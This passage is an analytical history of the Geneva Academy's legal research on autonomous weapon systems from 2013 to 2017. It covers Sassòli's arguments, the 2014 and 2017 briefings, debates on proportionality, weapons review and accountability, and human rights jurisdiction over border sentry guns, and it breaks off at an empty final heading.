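# The Geneva Academy's work on autonomous weapons and military AI

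## The institute and its first work on autonomous weapons, 2007 to mid-2014

The Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights is a postgraduate teaching and research institute in Geneva, Switzerland. The law faculty of the University of Geneva and the Graduate Institute, a school of international studies in the same city, established it in 2007. Since 2013 its researchers have studied autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The researchers began by asking what existing law allows an army or a police force to do with such weapons. This question is narrower than whether states should ban them, which is the subject of most of the public debate.

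In 2013 nearly everyone who discussed autonomous weapons treated them as a future issue. Armed forces now use them against missiles, radars and warships, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Forces generally use them where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision, but the ICRC warns that the limits on where they are used and what they target are loosening.

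In 2007 the Geneva Academy succeeded a university centre for humanitarian law that had opened in 2002. In its own account, the Academy links the change to the UN's creation of the Human Rights Council in 2006 and says the founders wanted to extend Geneva's expertise from the law of war to human rights. The Academy runs master's degrees and short courses, publishes research and convenes officials and specialists. It is not a campaign group, and its publications on weapons give the researchers' own views. Some of its funding is Swiss public money. The foreign ministry helped to renovate the villa that has housed the Academy since 2009 and supported its online encyclopedia of weapons law.

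### The law in outline

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. It allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, but not those who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. Attacks must also follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a market. Distinction allows the commander to target the truck but not the stallholders. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, divides this rule into a ban on making civilians the object of attack and a ban on attacks that are indiscriminate in nature. Proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military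 advantage the commander anticipates. Precautions require feasible steps to reduce the harm, such as checking that the truck carries ammunition, waiting until the market closes, or calling off the strike if a school bus pulls up.

Human rights law protects individuals against the state in peace and, with adjustments, in war. When police or soldiers are keeping order, it permits potentially lethal force only as a last resort against a grave threat. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but under human rights law a police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer. Whether a machine's shot is lawful can therefore depend on which body of law governs the situation, regardless of how good the machine's sensors are.

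Two further provisions come up constantly in this debate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break the Protocol or any other rule of international law. IAI, the Italian institute of international affairs, considers that this wording clearly covers autonomous weapons. Under the older Martens Clause, people in situations not covered by treaties remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies.

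### The UN talks and the Academy's first meeting

Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought autonomous weapons before the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. He wanted a moratorium on them, the Arms Control Association reported. Twenty states replied, and several, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, wanted to move the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

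The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that the treaty consists of a framework convention and five protocols, and that its parties can add more. Campaigners often cite Protocol IV, which pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision that a majority could carry in the UN General Assembly.

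On 15 November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed without objection to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. Specialists would speak, states would respond, and the chair would report under his own responsibility, with no treaty text under negotiation. The parties held two more such meetings in 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

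From 3 to 5 December 2013, less than three weeks after the CCW decision, the Academy and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held an expert meeting on armed drones and robots at Divonne, a French town near Geneva. It comes first in the list of preparatory gatherings in *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham (2014), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a ban. Meetings at the US Naval War College, at Chatham House in London and at the ICRC followed within four months.

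The project behind the Divonne meeting covered both armed drones and autonomous weapons, which raise different problems. A remote pilot chooses a drone's target and fires, so the hard legal questions are mostly about where and against whom a state may use force at all. An autonomous weapon raises the additional question of whether anyone has made the judgements that the targeting rules require. The Geneva Academy's project page, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, lists Stuart Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann as the researchers. The resulting November 2014 briefing had only autonomous weapons in its title.

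On 2 December 2013, the day before the Divonne meeting opened, the Academy launched its Weapons Law Encyclopedia, a free website with a paid phone app. Work had begun in December 2012 with Austrian and Swiss government money, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Geneva Academy Launches Weapons Law Encyclopaedia* (2014). Maya Brehm, who wrote the Academy's 2017 briefing, carried out the project. The encyclopedia described weapons, the harm they do and the rules that apply to them, in terms a non-specialist could follow. The Geneva Academy's *Weapons Law Encyclopedia* page justifies the project on the grounds that no specific treaty regulates most of the weapons that soldiers and police use, and that the implications of human rights law for particular weapons are "as yet, ill-understood". The Academy last updated the encyclopedia in 2017 and has since taken it offline.

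### Sassòli's case for the machine

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, made the boldest early argument by someone associated with the Academy. He was the first president of its board, from 2007 to 2012, and later its director, from 2018 to 2020. He addressed the CCW meeting on 14 May 2014, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists him as speaking from the Academy. That year he also published the argument at length in *International Law Studies*, the journal of the US Naval War College.

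In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) argued that autonomous weapons may lead to better respect for humanitarian law if three things become possible. The machine must be able to perceive the information it needs to comply with the law, it must be able to apply the law to that information, and its makers must be able to ensure that it does nothing they did not want it to do.

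Sassòli defined autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons that learn or adapt as circumstances change and, ideally, select and engage targets in an open, unstructured and shifting environment. He wrote that no existing weapon could do this, though people on all sides agreed that one might within twenty years. Some systems already met a looser definition covering any weapon that selects its own target, which is why the ICRC can say today that autonomous weapons are in use. States at the 2014 meeting did not settle on a definition. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, France and the United States thought it was too early for one. Sassòli also objected to the usual distinction between humans "in" the loop (approving each attack), "on" the loop (supervising with the power to stop it) and "out of" the loop (absent). He pointed out that someone always programs the machine,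 so human involvement is a matter of degree.

Sassòli claimed that autonomous weapons have several advantages over human soldiers. He had seen people commit many violations in real wars and had seen none by robots, though he conceded that no robots had been there. He argued that only people can deliberately decide to break the rules they have learned, and that a robot has no hatred, fear, hunger, fatigue or survival instinct. The lack of a survival instinct is probably his strongest point, because soldiers often kill to avoid being killed. A machine that its owners are willing to lose can hold its fire until it has established that the target is legitimate. It can also take in more information at once than a person can, and process it faster. Sassòli also thought it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire.

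That last step makes compliance depend on the weapon's design rather than on decisions on the battlefield, which has risks as well as benefits. An engineer's bad decision is repeated in every copy of the weapon, whereas a soldier's affects one attack. Governments also order some violations as policy. Sassòli repeated a line from Heyns's 2013 report, "Robots do not rape." Heather Roff answered the next day for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of these weapons. In the ICRAC (2014) statement she called the argument "politically myopic and insensitive", since rape in war has often been an instrument of the state. A government that orders atrocities will not buy machines programmed not to commit them. Sassòli's advantages are therefore real for crimes committed in panic or rage, but they do little to prevent crimes ordered by commanders.

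He was also more cautious about the near term than his reputation among campaigners might suggest. In March 2014, two months before the CCW meeting, he said he could not rule out that engineers would one day build a machine as good as the average soldier at telling targets from civilians. He considered perception the main obstacle. Until then, he thought it wise to limit autonomous weapons to intense fighting against declared enemy forces, where no proportionality assessment was needed. Even there, the weapons would have to recognise when someone was surrendering. He did not expect machines to be capable of counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians, for some time.

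### Who has to obey the law

Sassòli argued that humanitarian law binds only human beings, so a machine cannot break it, and the duties fall on the people who build, program and deploy the weapon. The rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Unlike some lawyers, Sassòli did not read this phrase as requiring a person to decide at the time and place of the strike. Planners may be far away and may have finished their work long before, provided that they define the parameters under which the machine attacks, make sure that it keeps to them, and see that it has the information it needs to apply them. Nobody can meet those conditions without understanding what the machine will treat as a target and what its sensors are likely to miss.

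Programmers are a harder case, because most of humanitarian law applies only once a conflict has begun and they work in peacetime. Sassòli proposed extending the law to any state conduct aimed at having effects during an armed conflict. As a fallback, he argued that a state that goes to war with a weapon it programmed to ignore the law has, from the first day, failed to take feasible precautions. He admitted that the criminal responsibility of individuals was trickier than the state's responsibility, and he listed the accountability of producers and programmers among the points that states still had to clarify.

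Sassòli also reinterpreted the rules on precautions, arguing that what counts as feasible depends on what the people using the machine could do, not on what the machine could do. If a human pilot could have waited and looked again, the army cannot excuse itself by saying that its robot lacked the function. Because an attack must be called off if it turns out to be unlawful, designers must make the weapon as good as a person at noticing changes around it. Sassòli wanted the machine compared with the average soldier for each attack, and not used for any attack in which it could not meet that standard. Heyns, speaking that same spring, expected people to hold machines to a considerably higher standard than soldiers, as they already do with technology in general.

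### Can anyone program proportionality?

The most familiar objection was that proportionality cannot be reduced to a calculation. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told the CCW meeting that assessing proportionality takes an experienced commander's judgement, and that no quantitative method exists for weighing military advantage against civilian lives. Thomas Nash, director of the disarmament group Article 36, said in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* (Nash, 2014) that the law requires human commanders to make "deliberative case by case judgements" on individual attacks.

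Sassòli argued that targeting decisions call for an objective assessment of facts, not subjective value judgements. Military manuals describe the proportionality test as subjective, but he suspected that they were describing a regrettable practice rather than a legal requirement. He would have liked states to agree on a formula, listing which factors count and which do not, for human operators as well as machines. He saw an unexpected benefit in autonomous weapons, because states that wanted them would have to settle what the rule means. Programmers would have to specify what commanders can leave unstated, such as how many civilian deaths a given bridge is worth.

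The argument is attractive, but I doubt it is sufficient. Agreement on a formula would make the judgement consistent and open to inspection, but the formula would still contain a value judgement, made once in advance and then applied everywhere. Sassòli himself thought it might be impossible to draw up indicators for the endless variety of real situations. The disagreement has continued, and a January 2023 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) took Nash's side, stating that such judgements rest on values and interpretation, not on numbers or technical indicators.

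Sassòli could imagine a robot estimating the danger to civilians, but he thought military advantage was the real difficulty, because the value of a target changes with the commander's plans and with events on both sides. For example, an attacker's own troops may need a bridge that was worth destroying a few hours earlier. He concluded that, except where the risk to civilians is nil or negligible, even a perfectly programmed machine could not apply the proportionality rule without constant updates from people. He called this the most serious humanitarian-law argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. In her summary of his CCW talk, Wareham reports him as saying that autonomous weapons would be better able to evaluate military advantage. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote, and she probably left out a condition.

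### The objection from unpredictability

All three speakers on the first legal panel held that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called existing law adequate, and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University called a ban unnecessary. Pakistan's delegation noted that the panel was unanimous and said it was "highly debatable" to apply the old principles to what it called a killing machine. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. Sweden thought that humanitarian law effectively ruled out autonomous weapons at that stage. The ICRC observed that the panel had relied on "many assumptions and unknowns".

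Sassòli's largest assumption was that autonomous weapons would be predictable. The objection to it seems to me the strongest anyone raised that week, because his own argument depended on predictability. If people cannot foresee what the machine will do, they cannot remain responsible for it, and on his view only people can be responsible. France asked what "predictable" meant and how predictable autonomous weapons would be. Roff argued that their behaviour is probabilistic by definition, which would make effective control impossible. That reasoning is too broad, because it would also apply to artillery. Shells scatter, but the law can accommodate them because gunners know roughly how widely they will land.

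David Akerson made a better version of this argument in a second ICRAC (2014) statement. He said that these systems would be too complex for people to anticipate the conditions they would face, or to predict their behaviour even when nothing malfunctions. Gunners know the spread of their shells because someone has fired thousands of them on a range, but nobody can run an equivalent test for a weapon that adapts to surroundings its designers never saw.

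The closest Sassòli came to a reply was to say that every weapon can malfunction, and that drivers and traffic police deal with technical failure every day. This addresses breakdowns but not Akerson's case, in which the machine works exactly as designed. Sassòli's own condition still applies there: if the makers cannot keep the machine within limits they understand, nobody may use it. He thought a learning system could be restricted in this way, but presented this as an assumption about technology that a lawyer could not verify.

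The weapon Sassòli was prepared to defend would be fairly tightly constrained, given that condition and his requirement that people keep it updated on military plans. Most of the states that spoke at the meeting wanted "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions, a phrase that nobody had yet defined. Five of them, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan, asked for a ban. Sassòli had used the proportionality rule to reach a position close to the majority's, but he disputed most of the reasons others gave for it.

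## The 2014 briefing on autonomous weapons under international law

The project behind the Divonne meeting led to a 27-page briefing in November 2014, the eighth in the Academy's series. Nathalie Weizmann wrote it in a personal capacity, with Milena Costas Trascasas. Sassòli, whom the briefing often cites, had defended a machine that did not yet exist, based on assumptions about what engineers would achieve. *Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 2014) sets out, branch by branch, what existing law would require of such a weapon and its users. It covers the decision to use force at all, policing, fighting in armed conflict, the legal review of new weapons, and accountability when something goes wrong.

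### Which weapons the briefing covers

The briefing covers weapons that select and engage targets "without a human override". This excludes many weapons that the US Department of Defense counts as autonomous, such as a gun with a working stop button. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy directive that the briefing cites, includes a category of "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The revised directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs no further input after activation, even if its operators can override it.

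Whether Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas describe it as automatic. The U.S. Navy says on one page that Phalanx "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages" and that it is capable of "autonomously performing" much the same functions. The 2012 directive allows supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets. That category includes guns like Phalanx. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) call it highly automated and note that some people would call it autonomous.

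There is a reasonable case for the briefing's narrower definition, because someone who can stop an attack can still be asked why they let it continue. But a person must be able to use the override in time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. A sailor who has only that long to understand a radar picture and object can provide only fairly limited supervision. If an override that nobody could use in time were enough, manufacturers could take any weapon outside the briefing's definition by adding one.

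The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums still have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

### Resort to force and policing

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state may also consent to foreign military action on its own territory. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas hold that these limits apply whatever the weapon. A government that sends an autonomous weapon over a border needs the same justification as one that sends a tank battalion. They worry that governments may resort to force more readily when their own troops are not at risk.

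Anderson and colleagues reply that this concern applies equally to remotely piloted drones, and that artillery and long-range missiles also weaken political restraints on force without being illegal. They add that soldiers who are out of danger have less reason to answer a threat with heavy fire. Both sides could be right, since a government might start more wars and conduct each more carefully. The Charter prohibits the same wars either way, so the worry is about how much restraint has come from fear of casualties and how much from law.

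The law enforcement rules are harder for an autonomous weapon to meet. It would have to establish that a particular person posed a grave threat at that moment, and it would have to be able to choose capture over killing. A weapon that can only fire or hold its fire does not have that choice, however well it recognises people, because it cannot make an arrest or talk someone into putting down a knife. The same problem arises in war zones, where soldiers at checkpoints or in occupied territory are often doing police work.

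### What the targeting rules require

During fighting, the rule of distinction in Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about their status. Soldiers apply this rule without a numerical threshold, but for a machine, someone has to decide how confident it must be before it fires, and whether that threshold should be the same for a tank as for a man carrying something long and thin. The machine must also handle changes of status, because a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and a soldier gains it by surrendering.

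Weizmann and Costas Trascasas accept that people can judge proportionality before launch, provided the judgement stays valid for as long as the weapon is operating. This is demanding, because an estimate that a road is empty may be wrong half an hour later. The condition pushes commanders towards short missions over small areas, and American policy has moved in the same direction. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete their attacks within the time the commander intended. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added a geographic limit, and a weapon that cannot keep within these limits must break off the attack or seek further input from its operator.

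The machine could also do some of the weighing. Anderson and colleagues imagine a weapon that fires without human approval unless it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a set level, in which case it refers the decision to a superior. No weapon in 2014 could estimate such harm or assess whether someone was a civilian, and they described research on these abilities as still theoretical. Even with these abilities, the problem Sassòli raised would remain, because a target's value changes.

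The duty to take precautions is the hardest for weapons within the briefing's definition to meet, because it includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Without an override, an officer watching on a screen may see the problem but be unable to intervene, so the weapon would have to detect the change and stop by itself. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas argue that technical limits do not excuse a failure to do so, and Sassòli had reasoned similarly about what is feasible. An army whose weapon cannot detect a change in its surroundings must use another weapon or not attack the target.

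Speed sometimes helps here. Anderson and colleagues recount that during the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. Less can change when there is less time between identifying a target and striking it. This argument favors weapons that fire within seconds of identifying a target, but it does little to support weapons that circle for an hour searching for one.

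### A constructed example: one weapon, two places

Suppose an army has a small anti-tank drone that nobody can recall once it is released. It circles for up to ten minutes over an area two kilometres square, and either dives on the first object whose heat, size and outline match a tank's or destroys itself if it finds none.

The commander first releases the weapon over desert where reconnaissance shows only six enemy tanks. A fairly crude sensor is enough to satisfy distinction, mainly because the commander has chosen a place with nothing else in it. There are no civilians to weigh against the military advantage, so the proportionality judgement is easy, but it must hold for ten minutes. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in that time, so the commander needs to know what is on the roads for ten kilometres around the search area, which is a feasible precaution in a desert.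 There is still a risk that a tank crew will try to surrender to a machine that cannot recognise a white flag, and a careful commander would not launch if surrender looked likely. Otherwise the attack is probably lawful.

Now the commander releases the same drone over a town that the six tanks have entered. Fire engines, buses and excavators are also large, hot and made of metal, and the drone's record in the desert is little guide to how often it would confuse them with tanks. Even if it recognised tanks perfectly, the commander would not know whether it would first find the one in a railway yard or the one parked under a block of flats. The commander therefore has no single figure for expected civilian harm to compare with the value of destroying a tank. The drone has no information about who is in the flats, and if a family walks out of the door, nobody can call off the dive. A soldier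 guiding a missile could have waited or steered away. Since the army has such missiles, releasing the drone would breach the rules on precautions, and very likely the rule on proportionality.

Most arguments about these weapons focus on whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians. The attack in the town would be unlawful even if the drone did its part of that task perfectly.

### Legal review

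Article 36 applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon, so a review ought to begin before the design is fixed. A reviewer of a rifle can examine the bullet and leave the choice of target to the soldier, but an autonomous weapon has part of the targeting built in. The reviewer has to examine what it recognises, what it does when identification is uncertain, and whether it stops when circumstances change, in the surroundings where the army intends to use it. A sensible reviewer would approve the drone in the example for use in deserts and prohibit its use over towns.

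The United States is not a party to Protocol I, but its 2012 directive shows what a weapons review process can look like. Weapons that need senior approval go through a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before they reach the troops. Officials may ask to waive requirements other than the legal review for urgent military need. After any later change, testers must check that the safety features still work and test each new operating state of the software. The 2023 version adds another senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved.

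Weizmann and Costas Trascasas point out that unpredictable systems are hard to test. Even if a system makes no wrongful attack in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in a hundred, and only in conditions like those of the trials. An enemy will try to create different conditions. If the weapon goes on learning in the field, it may no longer be the version the lawyers approved. A state could freeze the software between reviews to keep them meaningful, but this would sacrifice the adaptability that made the weapon attractive.

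Outsiders can seldom check states' weapons reviews because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish them. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas identified what they regarded as the only treaty clause that sets conditions for an autonomous weapon. It is in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs but excludes from its definition certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. To qualify for the exclusion, each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Some anti-tank artillery shells meet these conditions. They release two submunitions that scan the ground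 as they fall and fire at objects they classify as vehicles.

These shells have no override, so they fall within the briefing's definition, but Phalanx does not. The clause is a weak precedent, though, because it exempts a weapon from one ban without declaring it lawful. Its drafters were mainly worried about wide-area effects and unexploded bombs that kill farmers years later. Under the clause, the submunition must find a target object, but it does not have to tell a tank from a bus.

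The briefing's claim that the cluster munitions clause is the only one is true only if a weapon must choose among possible targets to count as autonomous. That is a sensible reading of "select", and the American directive leaves mines out too. But Anderson and colleagues observe that mines would count as autonomous if being triggered were a form of selecting. Treaties have set conditions for mines since 1907, and the CCW's protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves. These older rules are a better precedent than the cluster munitions clause for limiting how long a weapon may stay active without supervision.

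### Who answers when it goes wrong

An autonomous weapon might kill forty people at a wedding without anyone intending it. The briefing considers which people and bodies might be answerable for such deaths, and there is a difficulty with holding each of them responsible.

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible. Someone who releases a weapon over a market knowing that it cannot recognise civilians is as guilty as if they had fired it by hand. Command responsibility, which holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew or should have known about, fits badly because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. And a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon lacks a guilty mind. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between, where a brigade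 sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier and the tanks scatter before it arrives. If the swarm hunts them down one by one and the attack breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

Programmers are further from the event and may have worked in a team of hundreds, none of whom understood the whole system. Deliberately writing code to kill civilians would be a crime, but accidentally introducing a bug would not. The International Criminal Court cannot try the company that employs them because it tries only natural persons, and national laws on corporate crime vary widely.

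Civil claims do not require proof of a guilty mind, but the victims usually live in another country, have little money, and would need to prove a defect in secret software. Courts may also protect manufacturers. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

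Only the state cannot plausibly shift responsibility for the weapon to someone else. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations, whether or not any individual was at fault, but state responsibility does not send anyone to prison. In practice, another government usually has to bring the claim, because victims can seldom do so directly and foreign courts generally grant states immunity for military acts.

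Heyns's 2013 report to the Human Rights Council had suggested several remedies. States could name the responsible person before each use, divide responsibility among those involved, or amend the rules on command responsibility. They could also fit the weapons with recording devices and review the recordings after every lethal use. Heyns also mentioned strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays without proof of negligence, and more emphasis on state responsibility. Recording seems the most useful, because it would show which of the other remedies could be applied. Naming someone in advance is riskier, because if that person could not have foreseen the attack, a conviction would be unjust and an acquittal would leave the accountability problem unsolved.

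### Schmitt against Heyns and Human Rights Watch

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas report a dispute about what follows from these difficulties. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict at the US Naval War College, wanted to judge autonomous weapons case by case. He separated whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is unlawful. The drone in the example would be a lawful weapon, but its use would become unlawful when it reached the town. Schmitt also denied that a machine's independence leaves nobody responsible, since people decide how to program it and when to send it out.

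Heyns argued that using a weapon should be considered unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for what it does. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, had gone further. It found no fair and effective way to assign responsibility, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and objected that they would remove human compassion from the decision to kill. Anderson and colleagues answered that much of the law of armed conflict exists to restrain what soldiers do out of fear, anger and vengeance.

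Schmitt has the stronger argument about weapons that people misuse. Existing law is enough to convict a commander who sends a machine he knows to be indiscriminate into a crowd. Schmitt can also point out that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. A pilot who bombs a wedding because of an honest and reasonable mistake has committed no war crime, and nobody concludes from such cases that aircraft are illegal.

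His opponents can reply that investigators can at least question the pilot, and may find that the mistake was neither honest nor reasonable. If a machine replaces the pilot, there may be no one whose state of mind a court could examine, so some killings that would once have led to a conviction would be treated as accidents. This is a loss that the case-by-case approach does not remove.

A gap in individual criminal responsibility does not by itself make an autonomous weapon unlawful. Heyns's argument depends on responsibility being impossible, but a state can still be responsible even where every criminal case would fail. The gap would lead to a prohibition only if a weapon were lawful solely when some individual could be punished for each wrongful death it causes. No treaty contains that principle. States could adopt it, and there are decent reasons to want it, but it would be a new rule.

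### The briefing's own conclusion

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas take a position between these camps. They think lawful use may be possible in static, uncluttered settings, but foresee great difficulty everywhere else. They do not call for a general ban, but they hold that nobody should use an autonomous weapon until it has been shown to comply with the law, which puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to deploy it.

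The word "static" is important in this conclusion. An uncluttered place makes a target easier to recognise, but a judgement made before launch will only reliably hold when the weapon fires if the place stays the same. Refugees could, for example, arrive on a quiet country road after the weapon is launched.

The burden of proof is the weaker part of the briefing's advice, because the government that wants the weapon normally conducts the review, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough, and it can keep all three secret. An army that follows the advice in good faith would use very few autonomous weapons, while a less scrupulous one could claim to have shown compliance and keep using them.

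## The 2017 briefing on human rights and armed border systems

The 2014 briefing dealt mostly with war and only briefly with policing. In May 2017 the Academy published *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), which reversed this emphasis. Brehm starts from human rights law and examines when an army or police force may use the more permissive rules of war instead. A shorter research brief summarised her findings for policy makers and advocacy groups, according to the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*.

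Brehm treats the law enforcement rules as the default. They cover nearly all force a state uses against people, in peace and in war, except in fighting an enemy. Humanitarian law relaxes them for the conduct of hostilities, but human rights law still applies alongside it. Most writers had started with humanitarian law because they pictured combat and because the CCW deals with weapons only as means of warfare. Brehm argues that humanitarian law would never be the only law governing autonomous weapons and often would not be the main one.

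### Why border guns

She uses the sentry weapon, an armed system that guards a border or perimeter, as her example throughout. Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to present it as the easiest use to justify, because it is defensive and confined to one place. If human rights law rules out even this use, it is unlikely to allow a weapon that finds and attacks people across a city.

The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDaam, stands in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. DoDaam advertised that it could detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away by night. Buyers could mount a heavy machine gun, a grenade launcher or a surface-to-air missile launcher on it. The original version could fire by itself, but this made customers uneasy, and Brehm describes a practice in which a human operator had to unlock the firing function. The company's engineers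 regarded that requirement as temporary. Israel's Sentry Tech guns along the Gaza border also needed an operator to pull the trigger. None of the sentry weapons in use in early 2017 attacked people without direct human intervention, so her analysis concerns autonomous attacks, the step manufacturers hoped to take next.

Reported customers for the Super aEgis II included three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, but also a royal palace, airports, power plants and pipelines. This supports her choice of human rights law, since few people who break into a place like a power plant are enemy soldiers.

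### Victims on the far side of the border

Human rights treaties oblige a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. An automatic gun can shoot people across a border, and the state that owns it may be even further away. If the victims are outside that state's jurisdiction, they cannot bring a complaint against it to the treaty's court or committee, although customary law still forbids it from killing arbitrarily.

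The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a state's jurisdiction can extend abroad when the state effectively controls an area or has a person in its power, for instance in custody. Its decisions on killing from a distance are hard to reconcile. In *Banković* (2001), it held that people bombed by NATO were not within the jurisdiction of the bombing states. In *Pad* (2007), it held that people killed by fire from Turkish helicopters near the Iranian border were within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of which side of the border they were on. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), it held that Britain had jurisdiction over people killed in security operations in a part of Iraq where Britain had taken over public powers. In *Jaloud* (2014), it held that a man shot at a checkpoint was within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands, which had undertaken to secure the area.

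Iraqis staffed the checkpoint in *Jaloud*, and Brehm infers from this that a state's own agents need not be directly involved. The case supports her conclusion less strongly than she suggests, because a Dutch officer had come to the checkpoint and fired at the car.

Commentators on armed drones disagree about how much control an attack from the air involves. Marko Milanovic reads *Al-Skeini* as excluding drone strikes. Nils Melzer thinks a state with enough power to kill a chosen individual must respect that person's right to life. His argument fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a machine that matches patterns selects a type of person rather than a named individual. Frederik Rosén bases jurisdiction on the drone's ability to watch people closely and strike immediately, but with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody watching.

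Brehm nevertheless concludes that people within range of an autonomous weapon must fall within the user's jurisdiction. The weapon watches them and may attack them under criteria they do not know and cannot influence, and they may be unable to get away. She adds that a state should not be able to avoid its duties by buying technology that reduces human control. The second argument is a good reason for the law to develop in this direction, but it does not show that the law had already done so.

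Later law has moved towards her conclusion, though unevenly. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee said that states' obligations on the right to life extend to people outside any territory they control, if the states' military or other activities affect that right directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way. People shot by a sentry gun would meet that test without any argument about sensors. The Committee also said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. Its general comments are influential but not binding, and some governments reject its view of jurisdiction.

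In January 2021, however, the European Court held in *Georgia v Russia (II)* that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people affected by the five days of active fighting in August 2008, because neither side controls an area while armies are contesting it in "a context of chaos". It distinguished cases like *Pad*, which it said involved isolated, specific acts with an element of proximity. A fixed gun on a quiet border resembles *Pad* more than it does a bombardment, so the ruling weakened Brehm's claim less for peacetime borders than for front lines.

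In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*, in July 2025, the Court found that Russia did have jurisdiction over people hit by its attacks across Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention. The judges distinguished the 2021 case instead of overruling it, reasoning that Russia had planned its attacks to take control of Ukrainian territory, which was the opposite of chaos. The ruling helps victims of a long, planned campaign, whatever weapons the attacker uses. It does not establish that machine surveillance creates jurisdiction, and a single burst from a border gun in a short clash could still fall outside the Convention.

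### Starting a war by accident

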